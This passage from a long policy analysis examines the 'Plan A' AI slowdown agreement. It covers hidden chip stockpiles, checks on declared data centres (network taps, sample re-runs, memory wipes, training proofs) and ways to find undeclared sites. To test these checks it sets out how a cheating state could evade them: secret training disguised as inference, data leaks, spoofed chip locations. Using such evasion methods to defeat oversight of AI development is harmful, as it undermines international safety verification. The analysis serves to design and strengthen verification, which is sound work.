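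How much the stockpiled compute matters also depends on the danger without Plan A. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it faster can hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, building up the stockpile could create a new danger.

### Capping compute instead

Davidson leans towards at least starting with the opposite policy, which would ban building new chip factories and AI chips but let capabilities rise slowly through better software. He accepts that this has two serious drawbacks. Larger models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones that reason in internal codes nobody can read, and software, unlike hardware, is likely to leak to covert projects.

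He suggests three ways to reduce the leakage. Companies could improve their security, and regulators could favour algorithms that need a lot of compute. Developers could also design software and chips together, so that the best software runs badly on the older chips in a hidden stock. The last idea seems promising against a project that can't get new hardware, but it would need new chips that differ a lot from those already in circulation.

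His main argument for starting with software is that it is easier to change course later. Governments that capped compute could later allow more chips, but those that had allowed a 100-fold increase would have to persuade owners to destroy hugely valuable data centres.

A contributor to the scenario prefers a similar policy, called Plan A*, in which governments tightly restrict the supply of chips. Algorithms would still advance, but more slowly, because researchers would have less compute for experiments. The contributor thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. One Plan A author replied that Plan A* was one of about five plans that could compete with the published one. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a version based on limiting compute would be easier to enforce.

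Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought regulation would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most, and had much more faith in governments' ability to control chips and factories. In the commenter's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training technique, and academics notice that its model seems smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also dealing with complaints about biased models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time diplomats discuss the technique, companies elsewhere have copied it.

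If the commenter is right, Plan A gives much less protection against covert projects. Even at half the recent rate of progress, each chip would become about 1.7 times as productive every year, and a 30-fold gap would close in about six years.

The commenter wanted to go further and dismantle the chip industry, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild if the agreement failed. This would remove most of the hardware that could fuel rapid AI progress, but an author replied that a hidden project might meanwhile improve its algorithms 10- to 100-fold and get within a few years of automating AI research.

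The table compares the position of a project with 500,000 H100e under the three policies. It does not account for chip failures, and for the third policy it assumes that governments destroy 99% of the legal stock.

| Policy | Project's share of world compute | Help from leaked algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Grow declared compute, slow algorithms (Plan A) | falls from 1 in 400 to 1 in 4 million by 2040 | little if regulation works, a lot if it doesn't |
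| Cap compute, let algorithms advance (Plan A*) | stays at about 1 in 400 | a lot, unless most advances need large scale |
| Dismantle the chip industry | rises to about 1 in 5 | little, as legal research shrinks, so it relies on its own discoveries |

If covert projects are the only concern, Plan A looks best, provided that regulators can slow algorithmic progress. If they can't, Plan A* looks better, because the leaks would happen under either policy and Plan A would also add the dry tinder.

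### Could a much better algorithm make a small stock enough?

All these policies would stop working if somebody found an algorithm so efficient that a small hidden stock of chips was enough for superintelligence. One critic of Plan A thinks researchers will probably discover and publish such an algorithm. Another reader noted that the human brain performs, by one estimate, about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of a single H100. On that estimate, Plan A's median estimate of the hidden stock could run about 1.5 million brain-like systems, if anyone knew how to build them.

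A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog made a similar argument about hardware. Analog devices, which use physical processes to calculate directly, might be a million or more times as efficient as today's chips, and the reader expected their use to start spreading between 2030 and 2035. A count limited to conventional AI chips would miss such devices. But the forecast depends on laboratory examples scaling up, and the reader offered no evidence that they will.

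In the discussion of Mowshowitz's article, a defender of the scenario replied that sudden leaps have rarely been possible with far less compute than the leading companies use. People have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success, and Plan A gives no particular reason to expect that to change.

This is reasonable for sudden leaps, but ordinary progress could have the same effect more slowly. To match a leading company with 15 million H100e, a project with 500,000 would need a 30-fold improvement, or about three years of progress at the recent rate. A project with 100,000 would need a 150-fold improvement, or about four and a half years. A single cluster of 16 H100e would need a nearly million-fold improvement, which would take more than 12 years. These estimates assume that every advance also works on small stocks of chips and that research continues at its recent speed,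 which Plan A tries to prevent. Still, a state with several hundred thousand chips could become dangerous through ordinary progress alone.

The critic proposed restricting the spread of research itself, much as the United States restricts knowledge about nuclear weapons and military radar. Only researchers with a security clearance could work on advanced AI, and the United States and China would each have officials in the other's laboratories. One Plan A author was open to stricter rules like these but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks.

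Another commenter's more basic objection was that, under the proposal, both governments would learn about any very efficient algorithm and each could then run it in secret. The critic conceded that this would still be very bad news and valued secrecy mainly for the delay. Secrecy would keep the algorithm from companies and smaller states, but the two governments most capable of running a covert project would have it.

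## Checking that declared data centres do not help a hidden run

The figures so far cover only a covert project's hidden chips, but the state behind it also owns declared data centres. If China had 18 million H100e in 2029 and hid Plan A's median of 1.5 million, it would have declared the other 16.5 million, eleven times as many. Using a tenth of those for the covert project would roughly double its computing power. By the earlier estimate of how a shortage of compute slows research, a 14-year project would then take about eight years.

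Declared data centres could realistically help a hidden run that uses reinforcement learning, because most of the work is generating attempts, which from outside looks much like serving customers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay for specialists in verification, concludes that declared data centres could generate attempts for a secret project while hidden sites did the rest of the work, and that the checks in current prototypes would hardly slow the project.

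### How strict the checks must be

An independent reviewer who assessed Plan A's verification proposals in July 2026 wanted checks that would make secret training in declared data centres 1,000 times slower. The low end of Plan A's interval for hidden compute is 0.1% of the world's total. If that much were hidden, then beyond a 1,000-fold slowdown the declared chips would contribute less to secret training than the hidden ones.

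This target is based on all the world's declared chips, but a cheating state controls only its own. In the example above, an 11-fold slowdown would mean the declared chips could contribute no more than the hidden stock does, and a 100-fold slowdown would limit them to about a tenth as much. If China hid only 200,000 H100e, keeping the declared chips' contribution down to that of the hidden stock would take about a 90-fold slowdown.

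The required slowdown rises as legal compute grows. If legal compute grows at Plan A's rates and the hidden stock stays the same, the slowdown would have to increase from 11-fold to 1,100-fold by 2033 and 110,000-fold by 2040. Even small leaks from declared sites would become much more valuable to the project.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split verification into two tasks. Verifiers must confirm that a data centre did the work its owner declared, and that it did no other work. The second check is needed because a site could pass the first while running an undeclared job on its spare capacity.

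The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, says it is possible, or soon will be, to verify how much compute goes to training and how much to inference (running a finished model). *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a design published by MIRI, considers such totals too coarse to catch covert development and calls for evidence about each job. That seems right, because the most useful help for a hidden project would appear in the totals as ordinary inference.

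### Checking work without reading it

A data centre's traffic contains trade secrets and customers' private data, and no company or army would let a rival read it. The MIRI design gets around this in five steps:

1. An optical splitter copies the light in the cable that connects a group of chips to the outside. It has no electronics, so both states can inspect it.
2. A device called a network tap converts the copied traffic into hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. Any change to the data changes the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the data.
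3. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The owner must load the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside the data centre.
5. Those computers, some from each state, re-run the job and report only whether it followed the rules.

The owner can't rewrite the records after learning which ones the verifier has picked, because altered data would no longer match the hashes.

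The owner also receives a copy of everything the verifier's tap sends out, and can recalculate the hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving. Each state therefore needs to trust only its own electronics. This matters because nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that security features built into the AI chips might eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but then China would have to trust an American chip designer.

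Some information could still leak from the sealed computers. The reviewer cites an estimate that physical isolation could reduce hidden leaks to a few thousand bits a second, for less than 1% of the data centre's cost. At 1,000 bits a second, stealing a trillion-parameter model would take about 250 years, but stealing a ten-kilobyte description of a new algorithm would take 80 seconds. One of Plan A's authors agreed that this was an open problem, though a smaller one under Plan A, which requires companies to publish most of their methods. Customers' data would still need protection.

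### Re-running random samples

Re-running a job shows whether the declared model, given the recorded input, produces the recorded output. As with spot checks of registered chips, a small sample is enough. If 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, verifiers can be 95% confident that fewer than one record in a thousand is false (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05).

The reviewer considers a site that sets aside 1% of its computing power to re-run jobs, with each re-run taking ten times as much computation as the original. Verifiers could then check one job in a thousand. An owner could therefore expect to get away with about a thousand false jobs before being caught, which is harmless if each job is small.

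Reuter and colleagues proposed rules in 2026 that would keep jobs small by requiring every output to be reproducible from a frozen copy of the model with little input and computation. One co-author says that about 2 megabytes of input is enough for a million tokens, and that any large training run would exceed the limits on data or computation by a factor of at least a million. The reviewer found the idea promising but had not yet worked out whether it succeeds.

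A re-run could also confirm that a site ran the program it declared without revealing that the program was secretly training a model. The reviewer knew of no proven way to tell training from inference by reading the code. Plan A's author replied that the regime would keep a list of approved models and inference software, so verifiers would only have to check that a site had used something on the list. This is a good answer for sites that only serve customers, but it doesn't cover sites with permission to train.

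Re-running a computation may not reproduce it exactly, because chips round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and sometimes the model's next word. In current prototypes, about 1% of output could differ from the re-run without arousing suspicion. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that this has to fall below 0.01%, because unexplained output could carry hidden data. The overhead of making results repeatable no longer seems prohibitive. A commenter on the July assessment reports that two AI companies, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines, already make results repeatable in production training, and that Thinking Machines puts the overhead at 5%.

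Honest sites would also fail some checks, because chips occasionally make errors. If errors affected one record in a million, checking 11,000 records a day would produce a false alarm about every three months. The MIRI design therefore requires the two states to agree beforehand on how they will investigate a mismatch.

### Accounting for the rest of the site

To check that a site ran only its declared jobs, verifiers would re-run a sample of them, record the chip time or memory each one used, scale this up to the full workload, and subtract the total from the site's measured capacity. Any remaining capacity could have been used for a hidden job.

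The essay proposes that this accounting cover more than 95% of a site's computation. It assumes that a developer might hide about 5% of its chips, so a further 5% from declared sites would add little. In the Chinese example, however, 5% of the declared chips is about 825,000 H100e, which would increase a hidden stock of 1.5 million by more than half.

It may be hard to account for even 95% of a site's capacity by counting arithmetic. Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and typically use less than half of their arithmetic capacity. An honest site would therefore seem to have more than half of its capacity unaccounted for. Owners could fill the gap with dummy calculations, but the reviewer doubted that this could bring utilisation to 99% without making inference more than ten times slower. Tracking memory use looks more promising, since a hidden job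 must store its own model in memory.

Power meters and heat sensors could separately estimate a site's activity. They are better than the chips' own activity reports, which an owner could falsify, but the reviewer showed that they can mislead too. At the reviewer's request, an AI model wrote a real training program whose power use over time traced the outline of a reclining man, though not perfectly. Any such check also first requires predicting how much power a given job should use on a given cluster, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

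### Limiting the data that enters and leaves

Chips sit in cabinets called racks, each holding roughly 100 H100e. In an AI data centre, one very fast network carries gradients between racks during training, and a slower one carries prompts and answers. Plan A would remove the fast network. This is probably the simplest measure to check, because inspectors can see whether the cables are there.

Removing the cables wouldn't achieve much by itself. The reviewer's rough figures, which came from ChatGPT, are 4 terabytes a second per rack for the fast network and 1 terabyte a second for the slower one, so verifiers would also have to install devices that cap each rack's traffic. The table shows how two possible caps would affect the training of a trillion-parameter model. The last column follows the reviewer's method and assumes that each rack trains its own replica, takes 10 seconds per step,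 and spaces and compresses its updates as Covenant-72B's peers did.

| Cap per rack | Time to send a full 8-bit update | Slowdown of training with compressed updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours | about 10-fold |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | about 900-fold |

Better compression would reduce these slowdowns. But a large data centre has thousands of racks, so losses from averaging their replicas would probably add to the slowdowns.

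The choice of cap depends on how much traffic ordinary inference needs, and estimates differ. The essay bases its estimate on Google, which processed about 480 trillion tokens a month on roughly 3 million H100e in late 2025. That is about 20 kilobytes a second per rack, well below a cap of 100 kilobytes a second. The reviewer expected a typical inference rack to need a few megabytes a second, so the assessment suggests a cap of 10 megabytes a second. Google's average probably understates the load on a busy rack, because many of its chips were doing other work, but the reviewer's figure is another ChatGPT estimate. Measuring traffic in a few working data centres would resolve the disagreement at little cost.

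Video needs much more bandwidth than text, so a strict cap would interfere with models that generate video or watch a computer screen. *Plan A* identifies incoming video as a particular concern, because an allowance high enough for video could also let in updates to a hidden model. Caps also do little to stop a declared site from generating attempts for a hidden one, since the two sites would exchange mostly text, which needs little bandwidth.

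### Clearing memory

If verifiers regularly erase a rack's memory and allow only an approved model to be loaded again, a hidden job loses its progress. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes how an owner can prove the erasure. The owner fills the entire memory with random numbers supplied by the verifier, who then asks for the numbers at certain locations. The owner can answer correctly only if the numbers fill the memory, which leaves no room for anything else.

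The erasure has to be almost complete because, by the essay's calculation, a one-gigabyte model would fit into 0.005% of the memory of a rack with 100 modern chips.

In an early test by Amodo Design, a company that builds prototypes of verification hardware, wiping a rack took about 24 hours and still left more than 100 terabytes uncleared, apparently on its solid-state drives. Plan A suggests keeping those drives outside the racks. It interprets the test as showing that this would cut the time to 43 minutes, and says a faster method might take only a few minutes.

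If each wipe takes 43 minutes, wiping once a day would take up 3% of a rack's time, and wiping every eight hours would take up about 9%. With a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, a hidden model of 3 gigabytes would take a little over eight hours to load, so wiping every eight hours would erase it just before it was ready. The essay recommends wiping every few minutes, which would leave a wider margin and also stop smaller models, but this is impossible with 43-minute wipes.

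### Proofs of training

Some declared sites would be allowed to train models, and the agreement might limit the size of their runs. Zero-knowledge proofs could help check compliance with such a limit, because they let an owner prove mathematically that a computation followed certain rules without revealing the data or the model.

Until recently, specialists thought such proofs far too expensive, with one estimate putting the overhead at 500,000 times the cost of the training. Peigné - Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), argue that the overhead could be between 2% and 10%. Their system would not prove every calculation, only random samples:

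1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the training data, the initial parameters and the model's design.
2. During training, the chips publish hashes of intermediate results at every step, and a network tap independently hashes the traffic between servers.
3. An auditor picks a step at random. The developer repeats it from a saved copy of the model and proves that the results match the hashes.
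4. Each proof also updates a running total of FLOP and fails if the total passes the limit that the developer accepted at the start.

In step 3, the auditor checks 4,605 randomly chosen numbers. If at least 1% of the numbers were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be about one in 10^20 (0.99^4605). The auditor learns roughly how large the model is and how many layers it has, but not the rest of its design.

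The estimated overhead is for a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, and only part of it comes from measurements:

| Source of overhead | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making results exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | projected for better software; 1.6–3.3% with the current version |
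| Storing recent copies of the model | under 0.1% | calculated |

With the current hashing software, the total overhead would be roughly 3% to 12%, which is still acceptable. It would be higher for developers who split individual layers between chips, a common practice with very large models. Until somebody writes special software for it, making the communication between those chips repeatable reduces its bandwidth by 64% to 89%.

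The method may not work at all. Nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the step that calculates how to correct a model, for even a million parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call such a proof their riskiest milestone and concede that a fundamental obstacle would force them to rethink the protocol. The design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models like DeepSeek-V3 that use only some of their parameters for each token. So it could enforce a limit on a declared pretraining run, but for now it would not help with the arrangement that most worries verifiers.

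Proofs of inference are further developed. Researchers have produced them for a 13-billion-parameter model, each taking about 13 minutes of chip time. According to the MIRI design, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could make about 11,000 proofs a day. If all passed, verifiers could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of that day's requests broke the rules.

Plan A had considered these proofs too computationally demanding. The reviewer's tests on tiny models found that a proof took more than a million times as long as the original computation, but the assessment argued that proving one token in a billion would be enough. One of Plan A's authors accepted that they had overlooked this, then objected that each proof would have to cover all the preceding text, which would take about 10,000 times as much computation. The reviewer thought this unnecessary, but while replying noticed that an owner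 could secretly send out tens of terabytes before being caught, not the few gigabytes given in the assessment.

### One year or five

Plan A's verification technology would take one to two years to develop, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The July assessment gives no timetable. It reports few drawbacks to removing cables and capping traffic, but does not estimate the cost or effect of several other methods because nobody had finished designing them. Plan A's author agreed that several of these gaps should be listed as open questions.

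The essay is more specific about what could be secure after one year of preparation:

| Check | Standard that the essay wants | Ready within a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing fast cables | cables gone | yes |
| Capping traffic | 100 kilobytes a second per rack | yes |
| Re-running samples | less than 0.01% unexplained | probably, though perhaps not to this standard |
| Accounting for computation or memory | more than 95% accounted for | probably |
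| Clearing memory | every few minutes | perhaps impractical |

Its author thought that meeting any one of the last three standards would substantially slow training with today's algorithms, but knew of no prototype that met any of them. In a later note, the author was more optimistic and expected some prototypes within months, particularly for re-running samples and accounting for memory.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, expects verification of data centres to be possible "within a few years" of serious effort. Its summary table rates verification as impossible today and possible after five years. The report takes on a harder task than checking data centres that serve customers under supervision, because it assumes that splitting training between sites carries almost no penalty and that the rules also cover military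 and intelligence work. One version of its scheme needs special equipment in every data centre and a shared data centre that both states have verified.

These estimates are compatible if Plan A's one to two years refers to sites that only run approved models, and the longer period to sites that also train new ones. In the discussion of the MIRI design, its author likewise recommended starting with inference and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow about three years just for a deployable proof of concept. Five years of work starting at the end of 2026 would finish almost two years after Plan A's agreement takes full effect.

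Progress so far suggests that even the short estimate is ambitious. *Fides*, an open-source software prototype of Plan A's network tap, reports that Amodo Design graded most of the 17 engineering tasks behind the approach as not started or not on track. Some of the parts exist. For example, the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. But nacicankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, points out that engineers still don't know whether a split beam of light would be strong enough to monitor the fastest cables between chips, or whether factories could make secure taps quickly enough. The MIRI design's target is to keep the equipment below 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1%.

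The simpler checks may also work only for a short time. They rely on the fact that training currently needs much more communication than inference. The essay's author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that evade the checks, or less if AI were doing the research, and hopes that governments could use that time to put more robust security features into the chips themselves. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that chips designed for verification are six to ten years away. If they are right, the simpler checks would have to work for much longer than a year, and verifiers would have to keep improving them as training methods changed.

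## Finding undeclared sites

Better checks on declared data centres give a cheating state more reason to train elsewhere. Baker and colleagues reason that a cheat will choose the route where inspectors are least likely to catch it, so an agreement is only about as strong as its weakest check. Verifiers can search for the buildings, electricity, chips, money or people involved. How well each search works depends largely on whether the chips are in one large site, several medium ones or thousands of small nodes.

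### Satellite and thermal images

Rival states can search for undeclared sites by satellite without the suspected state's permission. Commercial satellites can pick out objects less than a metre across. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider this enough to identify specialised cooling units and movements of computing equipment.

Analysts can also estimate a site's capacity from images. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings and data on available chips to estimate that one Google site has a capacity of about 199,000 H100e and 237 megawatts. That number of H100e is about the low end of Plan A's interval for China's hidden stock. If China put even that much in one ordinary building, foreign analysts could probably estimate the building's capacity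 once they knew its location.

Finding the right building is harder. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that its map covered only 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia. A government could find more because it has better satellites and more analysts. But the companies on the map weren't hiding, and a covert project would not file public documents.

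Satellite images can also be used to check what owners announce. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by the Federation of American Scientists, found that activity on the ground did not always match the companies' statements at two known sites, Khazna's in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis.

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, which thermal images can detect. DataCentreNews UK reports that the satellite company SatVu took a thermal image of one of the largest bitcoin mines in the United States and said it showed which parts were running. This is SatVu's own claim, and the site was not secret. A hidden AI site might look much like a bitcoin mine, so verifiers can learn from a thermal image that a building uses a lot of power, but not what it computes.

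A state can make images less useful by building underground or beside another large source of heat, but unusual construction involves more outsiders. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have experience with underwater data centres, so a state that hired one would give that company's staff information they could report.

Satellites can also detect medium sites, although verifiers would have to rule out many more ordinary buildings of similar size. Satellites cannot help verifiers find small nodes.

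### Power records

An unexplained load on the power grid could come from a hidden data centre, and the size of the load would roughly indicate how many chips the site holds. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a verifier could obtain grid data by espionage or, with the suspected state's agreement, install its own meters. Economists have similarly compared China's electricity consumption with its reported economic growth to judge whether officials had exaggerated the growth.

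The main difficulty is working out what the power is for. Factories and ordinary data centres also use a lot of it, and a site with its own power station may not appear in grid records. National totals don't help, because Plan A's median hidden stock would draw about 1.8 gigawatts, less than 0.2% of China's average consumption of more than 1,000 gigawatts. A small node uses no more power than many small businesses.

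### Tracking the chips

A chip registry works however the sites are laid out, because it tracks chips instead of buildings. Scattering the chips makes a registry harder to evade. Rahman estimates that over ordinary internet connections, reaching 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much with small nodes as in one data centre. The evader must therefore obtain roughly three times as much hardware without anyone noticing.

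A registry needs either the suspected state's cooperation or records from foreign suppliers, and it can't reveal chips that escaped the initial count. Rahman also warns that an evader could combine tracked chips with older, unregistered ones. Regulators who looked only at the tracked chips would underestimate the size of the training run.

Offline licensing would go further by making chips stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence, so a diverted chip would soon become useless. Baker and colleagues note that the chips' own government could issue the licences while the other state watched, so a rival would not gain the power to switch off the country's computers. Chips already in use don't have this feature, though, and they will remain useful for years.

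### Timing a chip's reply

Some proposals would have each chip prove roughly where it is. The chip holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only a holder of the private key can produce it. The location check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
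3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. Other servers repeat the test from different places, which narrows down the location.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. In t milliseconds the signal has to travel to the chip and back, so the distance d between the chip and the server is at most

d ≤ 300 × t / 2 = 150t kilometres

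A reply after 4 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing would need at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The server sends a random number for the chip to sign, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away, but nothing can make it seem closer.

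Locating chips by their reply times suits export controls better than a slowdown agreement. It can show that a chip sold to a buyer in Singapore has not gone to China. But a covert project might take chips from a declared data centre and install them 20 kilometres away. That changes the reply time by less than a quarter of a millisecond, which verifiers could easily mistake for ordinary internet delay. To detect the move, they would need a server inside or very close to each declared site. Scher and Thiergart consider the imprecision an advantage, because states may be more willing to accept a check that reveals only a chip's general location.

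Someone who steals a chip's private key can defeat the check by putting the key in another device near the server. That device will send fast, correctly signed replies while the chip is somewhere else, and verifiers would not notice until an inspector looked for the chip at its registered address. According to Baker and colleagues, individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the hardware security of leading companies, so verifiers should expect a determined government to be able to do the same.

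A chip that stops replying also gives verifiers information. If thousands stopped in the same week, diversion would be an obvious explanation. Gradual losses are harder to interpret because chips also break. If 5% of a country's 10 million registered chips broke each year, 500,000 would stop replying for that reason alone, and inspectors would have to ask to see them.

Most chips now in use can't perform the check. Scher and Thiergart suggest attaching a second processor to existing chips, but inspectors can only do this to chips they have already found.

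### Why the memory limit matters

In April 2026, MIRI announced an amendment to the draft agreement that set a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, equal to the memory of 16 H100s. The limit applies to accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. Under the amended draft, owners have to register a cluster that exceeds either the memory limit or the speed limit.

An evader can make up for slow chips by training for longer or adding nodes, so limiting a node's speed only delays the run. Neither option gives a node more memory, so limiting memory restricts the size of the model, unless each copy of the model is split across several nodes.

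Nvidia's older A100 has as much memory as an H100 but less than a third of the speed, so under the original rule an owner could keep 50 of them, with 4,000 gigabytes of memory, without registering. Huawei's chips also have a lot of memory for their speed. The amendment lowers the limit for unregistered A100s to 16. Rahman estimates that it also reduces the largest model one unregistered node could train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

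MIRI says the change nearly doubles an evader's cost and requires five times as many nodes. Rahman's paper, published a month later, gives the same number of nodes but puts the extra cost at roughly 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. Both figures are plausible for an evader who uses A100s, because a group of 16 costs 32% as much as a group of 50. Five times as many groups would therefore cost 1.6 times as much, which falls between the two estimates.

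But many of Rahman's configurations already satisfy the new limit. His cheapest way to break MIRI's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP uses two nodes of 16 H100s each. His two most expensive cases also use nodes of this size, as does his cheapest design for 10^25 FLOP with a 1 gigabit per second connection per node. MIRI's claim that the amendment closes the loophole is therefore too strong.

The amendment still seems worthwhile because honest owners would hardly notice it. Research workstations and standard eight-chip servers with 640 gigabytes of memory would stay below the limit.

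### Following the money

Hidden hardware is expensive. Rahman estimates that a distributed training run on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B would need about $441 million worth of hardware. The median hidden stock in Plan A would cost about $47 billion at the price Scher and colleagues use for H100s, although newer chips may provide the same capacity for less money.

Banks in many countries already alert the authorities to suspicious payments. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in the early 2010s in which one such alert exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. Regulators could ask banks to flag large purchases of AI hardware and compare them with customs records. The United States already checks foreign buyers of military equipment before and after delivery, under its Blue Lantern programme.

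Such methods work well against a private company in a market economy. But a government can buy chips from its own factories, using a secret budget and banks it controls. Its foreign purchases are more exposed, because sellers, shippers and banks abroad keep their own records. Financial tracing can help whether a project is concentrated or scattered. A scattered project makes more payments, for premises and equipment in thousands of places, but each is smaller and easier to overlook.

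### Whistleblowers and interviews

The risk that somebody reports the project grows quickly with the size of its staff. Suppose each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of giving the rival convincing evidence, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 2% with 200 people, 18% with 2,000, and 86% with 20,000.

MIRI argues that nobody could keep a scattered network secret, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of nodes. That may be true of a project on Plan A's scale, but the largest network in Rahman's main results has fewer than 5,000 nodes. The one that breaks MIRI's limit has two, so a handful of trusted people could run it.

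Financial rewards can encourage people to report violations. The American financial regulator, the SEC, gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016, three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch helped secure a $415 million settlement, and the SEC awarded them $83 million. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reports of AI chip smuggling. A state that breaks a treaty may never pay a fine, so a reward programme for a slowdown agreement would need its own funding.

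Staff can unintentionally reveal a covert project in interviews, because it is hard for many people to tell the same false story. Interviews require the state to let verifiers speak with its researchers and engineers, whereas whistleblowing can happen without the state's consent.

Many people may know about a covert project and could be questioned. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably omit builders, maintenance staff and suppliers. If AI takes over more of the research, later covert projects might need far fewer scientists, though they would still need people to install and repair the hardware.

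### Who would report a violation in an authoritarian state

Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private evaders but not against states, because one country's programme can't easily reach insiders in another. An authoritarian government can also watch its employees, search their computers and punish them.

Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit a building under the verifiers' control, where they can speak in private. Everyone in a relevant job would go, and all visits would last the same amount of time, so that a visit wouldn't mark anyone as an informant. Verifiers could offer informants rewards and asylum.

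A state won't send staff from a hidden site to be interviewed, because it denies that their jobs exist. Baker and colleagues suggest using publications and social media to identify who should be interviewed. That could help, because a covert project would probably recruit researchers from declared companies, and verifiers could ask their former colleagues where they had gone. But Baker and colleagues concede that a state might defeat the scheme by using a small, loyal group in which each person knows only part of the project.

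People on the edges of the project may be more likely to report it than its leading scientists. They include construction workers, suppliers of chips and power, and staff in finance, procurement and legal departments. Some would work for foreign companies or travel abroad, where they could speak more safely. They might know only that somebody had ordered an unusual amount of cooling equipment, but that could be enough to direct a satellite or an inspector to the site. Many would fear for relatives at home, so offers of asylum would have to include families.

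### Intelligence services

Intelligence services can recruit sources, intercept communications and break into computers without the suspected state's consent. These methods might expose a project however its sites are arranged, because even a scattered project has officials who approve it and managers who coordinate it. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from national governments.

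The main weakness is that other countries can't easily check the evidence. Counterintelligence may also keep the rival's agents away from the few people who know about the project. Smaller countries would have to rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

### Challenge inspections

Inspectors who get inside a suspected site can count the chips and look for links to other sites, which gives much better evidence than an image or a power record. The suspected state has to let them in at short notice, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires for suspected chemical weapons sites.

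Rahman also cites the inspections, up to 18 a year, that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022. These are a weaker precedent than they seem because, as Wasil and colleagues describe them, they served mainly to count weapons and confirm conversions under the treaty. A government would find it harder to accept a search of a place where it denies having anything to declare.

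Inspectors also need to know where to go. If a state hid 94,000 nodes among 50 million homes and businesses, eighteen random visits would have about a 3% chance of finding at least one. A satellite image might be enough to justify inspecting a large or medium site. The state couldn't empty such a site before the inspectors arrived, but it could remove two servers from a home or business within hours.

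The treaty banning nuclear tests, which is not yet in force, would allow inspectors to search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. A similar rule for AI could help when verifiers know roughly where chips are but not which building they are in.

Because a scattered run can survive the loss of a node, Rahman recommends coordinating inspections across the whole suspected network.

### Which countermeasures Rahman recommends

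Rahman considers chip tracking, whistleblowing, limits on unregistered hardware, and conventional intelligence and police work the most effective measures. He advises against capping internet speeds or monitoring traffic. His ratings show how much depends on the evader:

| Measure | Against private evaders | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | high | low | extreme |
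| Internet traffic monitoring | very low | very low | medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium | low |
| Whistleblower programmes | high | low | very low |
| Memory limit | medium | medium | low |
| Challenge inspections | medium | medium | low |

To hinder covert training, bandwidth caps would have to be far below ordinary home internet speeds. At China's average speeds, Rahman's cheapest run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $34 million, only slightly more than the $31 million in his main results. Traffic monitoring is weak because most internet traffic is encrypted and the amounts of data involved are too ordinary to stand out.

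No measure in the table rates above medium against a state, and Rahman gives intelligence work no separate rating. He accepts that no single tool would defeat a determined government and relies on a combination of tools. That is reasonable, but registries, domestic payment records and interviews all depend on information that a cheating government can control, so they could fail together.

### Six layers or four kinds of evidence

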